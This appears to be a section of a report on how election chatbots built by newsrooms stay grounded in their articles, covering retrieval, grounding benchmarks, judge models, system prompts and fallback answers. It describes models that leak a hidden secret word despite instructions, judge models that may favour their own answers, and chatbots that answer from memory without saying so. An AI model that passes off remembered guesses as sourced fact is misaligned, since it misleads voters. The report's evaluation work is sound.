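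The makers report a lot about how much their chatbots are used but very little about errors. Aftonbladet's European election chatbot answered 150,000 questions in a few weeks, and its chatbot for the American election answered more than 600,000 on election day alone. Because a model can misread a checked article, checking the database can't by itself remove the risk of misinformation, although the newspaper claims that it does in an account for INMA, a news media association. The Online News Association's *Case Study* credits the European chatbot with "high accuracy and neutrality" but gives no error rate or method.

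Swedish Radio has published user ratings of its chatbot. In one month, users asked nearly 10,000 questions and gave half of the answers four or five stars, Noir reports. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy, because a reader who doesn't know the right deadline can't mark an answer down for giving the wrong one, and may give one star to a correct refusal. In its FAQ, the Post asks readers to check answers against the articles and says no such tool can rule out mistakes entirely.

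### Searching the articles or supplying them all

An operator with a small article set can skip the search and give the model every article. Banerjee and colleagues' 609 articles came to about 1.2 million tokens, so a million-token context would hold roughly 500 articles of that length, enough for many election chatbots.

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 questions. When the models received the ten best chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With whole articles, they answered 86%, 82% and 78% correctly. The comparison favored whole articles, because that version always included the right articles, along with 20 irrelevant ones, while the search had to find them among all 609. This makes the gap hard to interpret for a large archive. But the operator of a small election chatbot can give the model the complete set of articles,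 including every relevant one in the set, so the comparison is quite close to the choice that operator faces.

The test on research papers was fairer because both approaches drew on the same 11 papers. All five models still did better with whole papers. They also declined more of the answerable questions when given retrieved passages (24–40%) than when given the full papers (13–18%).

Models can still overlook things in a long context. In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues hid two relevant sentences in book-length text and asked models to cite both. GPT-5 cited each more than 95% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited one 65% of the time and the other only 21%. Irrelevant text can also interfere with the answer. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that long contexts work better when the evidence is spread across many documents, and retrieval works better when the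 evidence is in a few places and the search finds them. By that standard, "How do the candidates differ on transport?" suits a long context, and "When does article A say the freeze ends?" suits a search.

Retrieval costs less than putting the whole article set in the model's context. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one pass over 100,000 tokens at about 2.8 cents, and a retrieval attempt of about 2,600 tokens at less than a tenth of a cent. At those prices, the 600,000 questions that Aftonbladet's chatbot answered on the day of the American election would have cost about $17,000 with the long context and under $500 with retrieval. The real difference may be smaller, because many model providers charge less for text that stays the same from one request to the next, as a fixed article set does. A national newspaper might accept the long-context cost for one day,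 but a volunteer-run voter service probably couldn't afford it.

Some systems combine retrieval with reading the full text. In a method called Self-Route, the model first tries to answer from retrieved passages and reads the full text only if it judges the question unanswerable from them. Chen and colleagues object that this judgement can be overconfident. In the fare freeze example, a passage that has lost its condition looks like a complete answer, so nothing would prompt the model to read on. Their method, Pre-Route, chooses between retrieved passages and the full text before any search, using the question and details such as the document's type, length and opening lines. It performed better than Self-Route in their tests, though these used general long documents, not news archives.

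For a single election with a few hundred articles, it is therefore safer to give the model all of them by default, where the budget allows. No search can then miss an article or cut off a condition, and the model still has the dates to compare. An archive as large as Rappler's is too big to supply whole, so the quality of the search largely determines which questions the chatbot can answer.

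## How can one tell whether an answer is grounded?

A model can receive the right articles and still add information that isn't in them. The usual way to catch this is to split the answer into single claims and check each one against the articles.

### Counting claims

An article can support a claim, contradict it or not address it. The claim "Holm leads the race" is not grounded because it contradicts the poll in article C. "Norvale last raised bus fares two years ago" is not grounded either, because none of the three articles mentions it. An editor can correct the claim about Holm from article C, but has to look elsewhere to find out whether the one about bus fares is true.

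An answer has to be split into claims that can each be understood and checked separately. "It would cost 4 million a year" is unclear on its own, so whoever splits the answer must replace "it" with "the fare freeze". "Reyes, who leads the poll, promises a fare freeze" contains two claims, which need separating because the articles could support one without the other.

Suppose a voter asks the Norvale chatbot about Reyes and the buses, and the answer makes four claims:

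| Claim | Article cited | Do the articles support it? | Does the cited article support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes promises to freeze bus fares until 2028. | A | Yes | Yes |
| The transport authority puts the cost at 4 million a year. | A | Yes, article B does | No |
| A poll has Reyes at 46% and Holm at 41%. | C | Yes | Yes |
| Norvale last raised bus fares two years ago. | None | No | No citation |

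The model added the last claim from memory. Article A could easily have mentioned it, which makes the addition hard to spot. The simplest score is the share of claims that the articles support:

share of supported claims = supported claims / all claims = 3/4 = 75%

Citation recall is stricter, because it counts a claim only if the articles cited for it support it. Citation precision looks at the citations instead and asks how many of them support the claim they follow:

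citation recall = claims supported by their citations / all claims = 2/4 = 50%

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations = 2/3 = 67%

The cost estimate is grounded, but article A, which the chatbot cites for it, doesn't mention the cost. Dropping that citation would raise precision to 100% without helping the reader, so precision is of little use without recall.

ALCE, a benchmark that Princeton researchers published in 2023, scored both measures automatically. When a claim had several citations, ALCE didn't count a citation that failed to support the claim alone if the others supported the claim without it. The models that ALCE tested are long outdated, but the two measures are still useful.

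All these scores depend on how finely one splits the answer into claims. Counting "Reyes promises to freeze bus fares" and "the freeze would last until 2028" as two claims instead of one raises the share of supported claims from 75% to 80%, though the answer hasn't changed.

Some benchmarks avoid the problem by passing or failing whole answers, which makes their scores much lower. If each answer has ten claims, and each claim has an independent 96.5% chance of being supported, only 70% of answers will pass.

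### The main benchmarks

FACTS Grounding is the document test by Cheng and colleagues in which o3 scored 36%. People wrote its tasks. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request for something such as an explanation or a summary. Google published 860 of the tasks and keeps another 859 private so that developers can't tune their models to those, according to *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*.

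Language models called judges grade other models' answers. In the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each assess whether an answer is grounded, and the score is the average of their pass rates. The two judges also reject answers that are too vague.

Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often they hallucinate, meaning that they write something the source doesn't support. In late 2025 it replaced the test's 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, on subjects that include politics, because the best models had similar scores. Each model must summarise every article without inferring anything or using its own knowledge. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

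Vectara's second leaderboard also covers question answering. Its judge, FaithJudge, is a language model that is given human-labeled examples of hallucinations before grading. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) presents it as a response to the limitations of existing detection methods, and *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives some of its results.

The table shows scores from 2025. Newer models have come out since.

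| Model | Answers passed (Cheng and colleagues) | Summaries with a hallucination (Vectara) | Hallucination rate (*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | – | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | Over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | Over 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | Over 10% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | – | – |
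| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | – | 11.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked near the top in FACTS Grounding but missed Vectara's top 25, where the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Several other models built for reasoning also did poorly there. Perhaps they more often draw the inferences that Vectara forbids, though the leaderboard doesn't show whether this is the cause.

A newer version of a model can be worse at keeping to a document. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, far more than the margin of error of about two points. An operator who switches models should test again, even if the new one comes from the same company.

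Neither FACTS Grounding nor Vectara's main leaderboard reproduces the work of an election chatbot. Both give the model the right document, so they can't measure search failures. Every request in FACTS Grounding can also be answered from the document, whereas voters ask many questions that the articles don't cover.

### How good are the judges?

Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 answers. They published rates rather than counts, but the counts follow from the rates:

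| | 252 answers that people rated grounded | 68 answers that people rated not grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Passed 210, failed 42 | Passed 35, failed 33 |
| GPT-5 | Passed 183, failed 69 | Passed 22, failed 46 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 caught about two thirds of them but also wrongly marked more than a quarter of the grounded answers as ungrounded.

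Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 76% of the answers, less than the 79% that a judge would have reached by passing every answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original grading prompt had the highest agreement of any judge tested, 81%, but it caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded answers. That model was one of the judges in the first version of FACTS Grounding, so scores from that version may be too high.

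Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers so that both groups count equally. The F1 score for each group combines the share of its answers that the judge identifies with how often the judge is right when it assigns that label. Both current judges have a macro-F1 of about 65 out of 100, compared with 44 for a judge that labels every answer grounded.

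The current judges may be too harsh overall. On average, they passed 70% of the 320 answers, while people passed 79%. If the judges were equally strict with every model, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74%. But their strictness probably varies by model, because the same arithmetic would give a model with no grounded answers 42%, and o3 got only 36%. Answers that the judges failed for vagueness could explain some of that gap.

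Judge models may also favor their own answers, so Cheng and colleagues use two from different companies. Both judges were also among the models tested, and they ranked second and third. This doesn't prove favoritism, since GPT-4.1 and o3 did badly despite coming from the same company as GPT-5. Still, a newsroom comparing models would be safer using a judge from a company whose models it isn't testing.

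### How well do people agree?

All these judges are measured against human ratings, but people also disagree about grounding. In the Icelandic study by Einarsson and colleagues, 82 of the answers had more than one reviewer. Reviewers gave the same verdict on hallucinations for 73.5% of these answers, and on whether an answer was publishable with minor edits for 63%.

Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Two reviewers who ticked "no hallucinations" nearly every time, without reading, would agree nearly every time. Gwet's AC1 is a statistic that corrects for this:

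AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

AC1, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. For a yes/no question, it estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" verdicts.

The published figures imply that about 87% of the verdicts were "no hallucinations". Chance agreement is then 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 0.23, and AC1 is (0.735 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23) = 0.66. For publishability, the verdicts split roughly 60 to 40. Chance agreement is therefore higher, at about 0.48, and AC1 is 0.29.

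Kappa, an older statistic, has the same form as AC1 but estimates chance agreement as p² + (1 − p)². For hallucinations, this estimate is about 0.77, which is higher than the reviewers' observed agreement, so kappa is negative (−0.21). Einarsson and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa is unreliable when nearly all verdicts are the same.

That is a fair reason, but the negative kappa also points to a real problem. If each answer had two reviewers, disagreement on 26.5% of the answers would produce hallucination reports in about 13% of all verdicts, which is roughly the share that contained one. So when one reviewer reported a hallucination, the other almost never did. The 0.66 mostly reflects agreement on answers where no reviewer reported a hallucination.

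Einarsson and colleagues call the agreement analysis exploratory because so few answers had a second reviewer. The reviewers were social science students with a background in European affairs. Fact-checkers with the articles open might agree more often. Even so, a publisher that relies on one person to find unsupported claims will probably miss some.

### Faults that a perfect score can hide

An answer that repeats a figure that article B miscopied, and cites article B for it, scores 100% on all three measures. An answer can also mislead by omission. "Reyes promises to freeze bus fares and leads Holm by five points" is fully supported but leaves out what the freeze would cost. Einarsson and colleagues note that each source can pass inspection while the answer gives only one side of a dispute, and they recommend scoring balance separately.

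An evaluator can catch omissions by deciding in advance what a good answer must contain. Cheng and colleagues do this in a separate test about images, where people list the essential facts for each question and a judge checks whether the answer includes them. For a question about Reyes's transport policy, the Norvale list could include the promise, its end date and the cost estimate. Somebody has to write the list, and two editors may disagree about what belongs on it. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, use a panel of three judge models to check for subtler faults, such as softening a party's language.

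A chatbot that refuses every question makes no grounding errors. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate but publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. Its top 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95%. The Icelandic reviewers had to mark "there is not enough information" as a failure to answer, even when it was the best reply possible from the articles. To score refusals fairly, a tester needs to know whether the articles contain the answer to each question.

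The result also depends on which text the checker reads. "Reyes promises to freeze bus fares" passes when checked against a chunk that ends before the parking levy condition, but a careful checker reading the whole article would flag the omission. Checking against whole articles takes more work, but it can catch errors that began in the search.

### Checking each answer before the reader sees it

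The same test can run on a live chatbot. Software sends each finished answer to a checker along with the articles, and shows the answer to the reader only if it passes. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service of this kind, which takes the answer, the texts to check it against and a citation threshold. Vectara sells HHEM for the same purpose, along with a tool that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in operators taking the problem seriously.

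How much a check helps depends on the judge. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers contain an unsupported claim, and that the two judges from FACTS Grounding make errors at the same rates as they did on the 320 rated answers:

| | No check | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 1,000 | 818 | 706 |
| Ungrounded answers shown | 50 (5.0%) | 26 (3.2%) | 16 (2.3%) |
| Grounded answers withheld | 0 | 158 | 260 |

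With GPT-5 as the checker, the chatbot would withhold more than seven good answers for every bad one it stopped. Newer checkers are probably better, and short answers about bus fares should be easier to check than long ones about legal documents. But when most answers are grounded, even a modest rate of false alarms means withholding many good answers.

A gentler option is to remove only the claim that fails. The Norvale answer would lose only its sentence about past fares, and a false alarm would remove one sentence instead of the whole answer. This requires a checker that tests each claim separately, and deleting a sentence can also remove a qualification that the next one depends on.

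Checking costs money because the checker has to read the articles again. One check per answer would roughly double the estimated cost of Aftonbladet's 600,000 election-day answers, to under $1,000 with retrieval or about $34,000 with a long context. Checking four claims per answer separately would bring the total to about five times the original cost. Stored answers need to be checked only once.

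Checking a finished answer also makes the reader wait longer. Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, but here the whole answer must be held back until the check is done. Einarsson and colleagues discuss a related check, on whether cited web pages are trustworthy, and suggest that a public service may well find the extra pass worthwhile.

People can review only a sample of the answers on election night. The Icelandic reviewers received 1,500 krónur, a little over €10, per answer. At that rate, reviewing 300 answers would cost about €3,100. If 5% of the chatbot's answers were ungrounded, a random sample of that size would estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, assuming the reviewers judged correctly. The operator could also run the automatic checker on the same 300 answers to measure how often it raises false alarms on this chatbot's articles,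 which no public benchmark can measure.

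## How far can a system prompt hold a model to its articles?

Checking answers is slow and expensive, so most operators begin by instructing the model in the system prompt to answer only from the articles. The instruction makes the model less likely to answer from memory, but it can't remove anything the model learned in training.

### Why an instruction can't switch off memory

A model's weights store what it learned in training, and the same weights process the articles and produce every word of the answer. An instruction in the system prompt is more text in the context, next to the articles and the voter's question, and it can't shut off one part of the network while leaving the rest running.

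At each step, the network gives every possible next token a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here e is a constant, about 2.72. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, an instruction that lowers a token's score never brings its probability to exactly zero.

Suppose a voter asks about turnout at Norvale's last election, which none of the articles mentions. To keep the sum short, suppose also that the answer can continue in only two ways, with a figure from memory or with an admission that the articles don't give one. The scores are invented:

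| | Score of the figure | Score of the admission | Probability of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 2 | 0 | 7.39 / (7.39 + 1) = 88% |
| With the instruction | 0 | 3 | 1 / (1 + 20.09) = 5% |

The instruction helps a lot here, but about 47 of every 1,000 voters who ask still get a figure from the model's memory. A low temperature, like the one the Süddeutsche Zeitung set, would help. Software divides the scores by the temperature, so a setting of 0.5 doubles them and cuts the share of answers from memory from about 5% to about 0.25%. But if the figure from memory has the higher score despite the instruction, a low temperature makes that answer almost certain.

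Software can also block chosen tokens, but the operator wouldn't know which ones to block, because a grounded answer about the poll needs "Holm" and "41" as much as an invented one does.

A model can appear to obey an instruction to withhold something and still be influenced by it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, but it still influenced what models with 12 billion or more parameters wrote. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no such leakage. When the researchers told models to avoid any theme or imagery connected with the word, the stories moved away from its meaning instead. For example, a model hiding "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture.

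The secret word was in the context, not in the weights, so this is only an analogy for a political chatbot. But what such a chatbot learned in training could plausibly affect which of Reyes's promises it mentions first, even if it never states a fact from outside its articles.

Researchers who need to keep training knowledge out don't rely on an instruction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests how well models forecast events, and a model that already knows the outcome would spoil the test. The researchers therefore used only models whose training cutoff came before the period the questions covered. They also searched the models' written reasoning for later events, but warn that finding none doesn't rule out that a model drew on knowledge of them. The risk is higher with larger models because they remember more.

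Norvale's operator could copy this method and pick a model whose training ended before the campaign began. The model's only information about the campaign would then come from the articles. Its answers might still draw on training data about earlier events, such as the turnout at the previous election.

### Evrópuvefur's prompt, clause by clause

Einarsson and colleagues published the prompt that Evrópuvefur used with its article archive. The prompt is in Icelandic, and their English translation is about 150 words long.

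The prompt opens by calling the model an expert on EU affairs, the European Economic Area and Iceland's relations with Europe. Operators often begin prompts this way, and it may improve the tone. But an expert can answer without looking things up, so the opening arguably conflicts with the instructions that follow. Describing the model as an assistant that explains Evrópuvefur's articles would avoid the problem.

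The scope clause limits the chatbot to questions about Europe and Iceland's relations with it. The model should decline anything clearly outside that range in one sentence that suggests where to ask instead. The clause restricts which subjects the model can discuss, but it doesn't confine the model to the articles. A question about the 2026 referendum is within scope, though the archive stops in 2013. If someone asks about a parking fine, the model has to use its own knowledge to suggest where to go, because the articles are about the EU.

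The next instruction is "Base your answers on the accompanying articles." The model must also not "make up facts". Read literally, the two instructions would allow a fact that the model correctly remembers, because it isn't made up. In Norvale, they would allow the statement about the mayor's four-year term, and probably some false statements too.

The prompt then covers missing material: "If the context does not contain enough information to answer, say so." A keyword search by Einarsson and colleagues found a disclaimer of this kind in 70% of the archive answers and about 1% of the web-search answers. The web-search prompt has no such instruction, but the web also has far more material, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the instruction. The instruction leaves the model to decide what counts as enough information and whether to stop after the disclaimer or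 continue answering.

The software numbers the articles, and the prompt tells the model to cite them by linking to those numbers and not to invent any. The software can easily catch an invented number by checking it against the numbers it assigned, but a real number attached to the wrong claim is much harder to catch. The prompt also doesn't require a citation for every claim.

Finally, the prompt asks for an answer in the user's language, typically 150 to 400 words long. That length could cause trouble when the articles contain only one relevant sentence, because the model has to fill the remaining space. Letting the model answer in a single sentence would remove the need for padding.

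The prompt doesn't include today's date or the fact that the archive is more than a decade old. A model might work out the archive's age from the articles, but an operator can supply both facts in one line of the prompt.

### "Base your answers on" and "use only"

The instruction in Google's document test, to use "only the information provided in the context", sounds much stricter than Evrópuvefur's wording. In practice, both leave the model to settle some ordinary cases for itself:

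| | Norvale example | "Base your answers on" | "Use only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | A voter asks what a transport authority does, and no article explains it. | Probably allows a short explanation from memory | Forbids it, if read strictly |
| Arithmetic | Article C gives 46% and 41% but not the gap. | Allows "five points" | Unclear, because the numbers are in the article but the result isn't |
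| Inference across two articles | "Reyes has promised to spend 4 million a year" combines articles A and B. | Seems to allow it | Unclear, because each half has a source but the combination doesn't |
| Today's date | A voter asks who is ahead now. | Leaves the model to guess the date | Forbids guessing, but the articles can't supply the date |

Subtracting 41 from 46 is harmless. Calculating the total cost of the fare freeze is riskier, because the model would have to multiply 4 million by the number of years, and article A gives only the end date. The model could use an assumed start date that its answer doesn't mention, and the total would look as if it came from the articles.

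The inference about spending is worse because it attributes the transport authority's cost estimate to Reyes. Reyes promised a freeze, but neither article reports that Reyes accepts the authority's estimate of what it would cost. A comparison that attributes each claim to its source ("Reyes promises a freeze, which the authority expects to cost 4 million a year") avoids this error.

A model can't follow "use only" to the letter anyway, since it needs outside knowledge to read the articles at all. An operator can instead name the kinds of statement that must come from them:

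> Every statement about a candidate, a party, the vote or public spending must come from the numbered articles. You may explain an ordinary term in one sentence. You may add or subtract figures from the same article if you show them. Do not combine two articles into a claim that neither one makes. Today is 10 May. Give the date of any article you rely on. If the articles do not settle the question, say what is missing and refer the voter to the city's election office.

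Software would have to update the date every day. This is only a sketch, and whether it works better than a single line would depend on the model. The operator can test both versions on the same questions and articles.

### The trusted-domain experiment

Evrópuvefur's other prompt, for web search, lists nearly 100 domains that the model should prefer, such as those of EU institutions, the Icelandic parliament and Reuters. In April 2026, Einarsson and colleagues tested the effect of this guidance by having Gemini 3 Pro answer the 287 study questions twice with web search, once with the full prompt and once without its section on choosing sources. They changed nothing else. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer, split almost equally between the two versions.

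With the list, 21% of 1,183 citations went to listed domains, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. Citations to listed domains rose from about 160 to 250, while those to other domains fell from about 1,170 to 935. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that a system prompt influences retrieval but does not control it.

The 79% of citations that went to sites outside the list included some that the prompt permitted, since it allowed other reputable sources where they added something. The list also left out some obvious sources, such as RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, so each citation of RÚV counted as off-list. The deleted section also included instructions to avoid partisan sites as evidence and to prefer the listed domains to blogs and opinion columns, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the list and these instructions.

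The list hardly changed how often the model cited individual Icelandic outlets. It cited RÚV 50 times both with and without the list. It cited Útvarp Saga, the outlet the study's reviewers flagged most often, 10 times in each case. Citations of the news site Vísir fell from 121 to 107 with the list.

A small change in citation format may have mattered more. When Evrópuvefur's regular web-search system answered the same questions, it drew heavily on Útvarp Saga and never cited RÚV. It used the same model and search tool as the experiment, with a nearly identical prompt. But the experiment made the model return its citations as a separate structured list, while the regular system let it write them into the answer, and the two runs were a few days apart. Einarsson and colleagues can't tell which difference was responsible. Operators should therefore test the exact system that readers will use,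 including its citation format.

This experiment tested how well a prompt steers web search, not whether it can confine a model to supplied documents. The model could open any page it found, whereas a chatbot with a fixed set of articles receives no outside pages and can leave its articles only by drawing on memory. The 21% figure therefore doesn't mean that such a chatbot would stray from its articles four times out of five.

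A tester could measure how much an instruction to answer only from the supplied articles helps by giving a model the same articles and questions with and without that instruction, then counting the unsupported claims in each set of answers. The document test by Cheng and colleagues comes fairly close, but every task includes the instruction, so the test can't show how much difference it makes.

### Stronger ways to restrict a model

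An instruction is the weakest means of restriction, because nothing stops an answer that ignores it. Removing the search tool is stronger, because a model that has the tool might search the web even if the prompt forbids it. Without the tool, the model can't search, however the voter phrases the question, but it can still draw on its memory, the other source of outside material.

Requiring quotations also makes the model rely somewhat less on its memory. The operator tells the model to support each claim with the exact words of an article, and software looks for those words in the text. A simple comparison would catch altered and invented quotations like those the BBC found. The software has to withhold answers whose quotations are missing or wrong, since otherwise the requirement is just another instruction the model might not follow. The comparison also can't tell whether a genuine quotation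 supports the claim it accompanies. The chatbot could quote the 4 million estimate correctly and add that the freeze would ruin the city.

Checking the finished answer against the articles is stronger still, because it can catch that kind of mismatch, though the checker can make mistakes. Norvale's operator could combine the methods by removing web search, requiring quotations and sending only answers with valid quotations to the slower, more expensive check.

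The strictest option is to show voters only passages from the articles or stored answers that an editor has approved, with no newly generated text. A model could still choose which passage or answer to show. Voters would get fewer direct answers, but a person would have written or checked every sentence they read.

### Long conversations and insistent users

Longer conversations give a model more chances to draw on memory. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of containing something from memory, the chance that at least one of ten answers does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes the prompt works as well on the tenth question as on the first.

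A system prompt may not hold a model to its articles throughout a long conversation. After ten answers of 400 words, Evrópuvefur's 150-word prompt would share the context with 4,000 words of the chatbot's own writing. If the second answer included a claim from the model's memory, the model may repeat it later as if it came from an article. Evrópuvefur's restriction refers to "the context", which doesn't clearly separate the articles from earlier answers, so "the numbered articles" would be safer wording.

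Very long conversations can also exceed what the model can process. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explains that ChatGPT then cuts the conversation and gives priority to the newest and most relevant parts. Users may not know which parts the model still has access to. An operator who builds a similar system must ensure that it never cuts the system prompt. If the software has dropped article B by the time a voter asks "And what would that cost?", the model can rely only on its own earlier answers. The operator can avoid this by having the software search for articles again for every question, or by starting a new conversation after a set number of questions, though voters may find the restarts annoying.

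Voters can also push for an answer without any bad intent. A voter told that the chatbot's articles stop before the election result may well reply, "But you must know who won." OpenAI describes a similar case, in which a developer wants a maths tutor to give only hints. When the student demands the full solution, the model should keep offering the next step. Likewise, the Norvale chatbot should repeat that its articles don't give the result, and perhaps mention where the voter can find it. Other users deliberately try to make a chatbot ignore its instructions, and no system prompt can guarantee that they will fail.

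A question can also contain a claim that none of the articles supports, as in "Now that Reyes has dropped the fare freeze, what is the new plan?" A model that accepts the claim will give an ungrounded answer even if it uses nothing from memory. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. An operator can also tell the model in the system prompt to check the voter's claims against the articles before answering.

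A prompt that used to work can fail after a model update. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Most ChatGPT users probably welcomed the change, but a restricted chatbot depends on the model declining to answer when the articles don't contain the answer. This is another reason to retest the prompt after an update.

### What developers let operators do

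How well a model follows an operator's restriction depends partly on its training, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on how their models should follow such restrictions. Anthropic released Claude's current constitution in January 2026 to replace a list of principles from 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the principles to critique and revise its own answers during training.

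Askell and colleagues' rules let an operator stop Claude from producing content unrelated to the operator's main purpose. If the operator's wishes and the user's truly conflict, Claude should lean towards the operator's, with exceptions. For example, Claude shouldn't follow the operator if that would mean withholding information in a way that damages users' interests, or keeping users from help they urgently need. A voter who asks where to vote an hour before the polls close could arguably fall under one of these exceptions. The operator can avoid the conflict by putting the election office's contact details in the prompt.

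OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from developers (its word for operators), then those from users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one in letter and spirit. The company gives developers broad freedom to restrict their chatbots because it expects those who restrict them too much to lose customers to competitors. That reasoning applies better to recipe apps than to a government-funded information service or a town's only newspaper, whose readers may have nowhere else to go.

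The two companies' examples differ on requests that the prompt doesn't mention. OpenAI imagines a recipe app whose user asks for sports news, and says the model should decline even though the developer never ruled out sports. Askell and colleagues imagine a customer service chatbot for a software product whose user has a general coding question. Claude can usually help, because the operator would probably want it to. Coding is much closer to software support than sports is to cooking, so the rules may be more alike than the examples suggest. An operator who wants a firm boundary should write it down, as Evrópuvefur did.

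Both companies want users to know when a restriction affects them. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. Askell and colleagues also don't want Claude to give a weaker answer while implying it is doing its best.

OpenAI gives the example of a developer who allows only metric units and a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles. According to OpenAI, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it unhelpful to simply refuse, and misleading to give the distance in kilometres without mentioning the conflict.

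If a voter asks who won in Norvale, the equivalent reply would be, "My articles don't include the result. The latest one, from 8 May, reports a poll with Reyes at 46% and Holm at 41%." A summary of the poll alone would be like the unexplained answer in kilometres, and the voter might mistake the poll for the result.

OpenAI's models should keep the text of a system prompt private by default, even if the developer hasn't explicitly marked it as confidential. A reader who asks a chatbot about its rules may therefore get an incomplete answer, so the operator should describe the restriction on the page where the chatbot appears.

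These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. In March 2026 it introduced tests to measure how closely they follow it (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

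## What happens when the articles do not contain the answer?

Suppose it is 14 May in Norvale. Holm won the election two days ago, but nobody has added an article about the result, and the chatbot's model finished training in January. Turnout at the previous election was 48%. The model, however, is most likely to produce 52%, the figure from the election before that. A voter asks who won and what turnout was last time, and the chatbot can reply in four ways:

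| Reply | "Who won?" | "What was turnout last time?" |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "The articles don't give the result." | "The articles don't give turnout." |
| Decline and refer | "The articles don't give the result. The city's election office publishes it." | "The articles don't give turnout. The election office has figures for past elections." |
| Labelled fallback | "The articles don't give the result. From general knowledge, Reyes won." | "The articles don't give turnout. From general knowledge, it was 52%." |
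| Unlabelled fallback | "Reyes won." | "Turnout was 52%." |

Declining to answer can't mislead the voter about either fact, but it gives the voter no help. Adding a referral is an easy way to fix much of that, provided the operator supplies the contact details, because a phone number that the model generates from its training can be as wrong as a turnout figure.

When the chatbot answers from general knowledge and labels the answer that way, the voter gets a turnout figure and a reason to doubt it. Here the figure is four points off, though with better training data it could have been exactly right. The model can only guess the winner, probably from the poll in article C, so the "general knowledge" label is also false.

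Unlabelled fallback gives the same wrong answers as labelled fallback, but without the warning. If the chatbot's page promises answers from the local newspaper, readers will reasonably assume the 52% figure came from the newspaper, and an editor who wants to correct it won't find it in any article.

### Three models with the evidence removed

The *Polistemics* benchmark shows which of these replies some recent models give. Peters and colleagues took their material from the Wahl-O-Mat and the StemWijzer, German and Dutch voting advice applications that compare a voter's views with parties' stated positions. For the 2025 national elections, each party had marked whether it agreed with a series of policy statements and explained why. That gave 485 positions from seven German and eight Dutch parties.

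A language model rewrote each explanation as a passage of four to six sentences that opened with the party's position. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash the passage and asked for the party's position on the statement. They repeated the test with five altered kinds of evidence. The scores below are averages of the three models for Germany:

| Evidence | What the model received | Score |
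|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | One passage with a clear position | 97% |
| Absent | A note that there were no documents | 86% |
| Vague | A passage rewritten to hide the position | 85% |
| Contradictory | The passage plus another giving the same party the opposite position | 80% |
| Noisy | The passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within a point of 97% |
| Counterfactual | A passage giving the party an opponent's position | Within a point of 97% |

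These scores measure how well the answers followed a set of rules, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the answers were true. Three judge models checked each answer against up to 13 yes/no questions, and the majority verdict counted. The questions covered whether the answer represented the evidence faithfully and stayed impartial. They also covered whether its certainty matched the evidence, so a firm answer passes only when the passage is clear.

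When the articles lacked the evidence, the score counted only the judges' verdicts on whether the answer avoided a firm position, acknowledged the gap, and kept to the supplied material. GPT-5.4 scored 100% because it always abstained. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%. Both almost always acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but often then stated the party's position anyway, a behaviour labelled "fallback".

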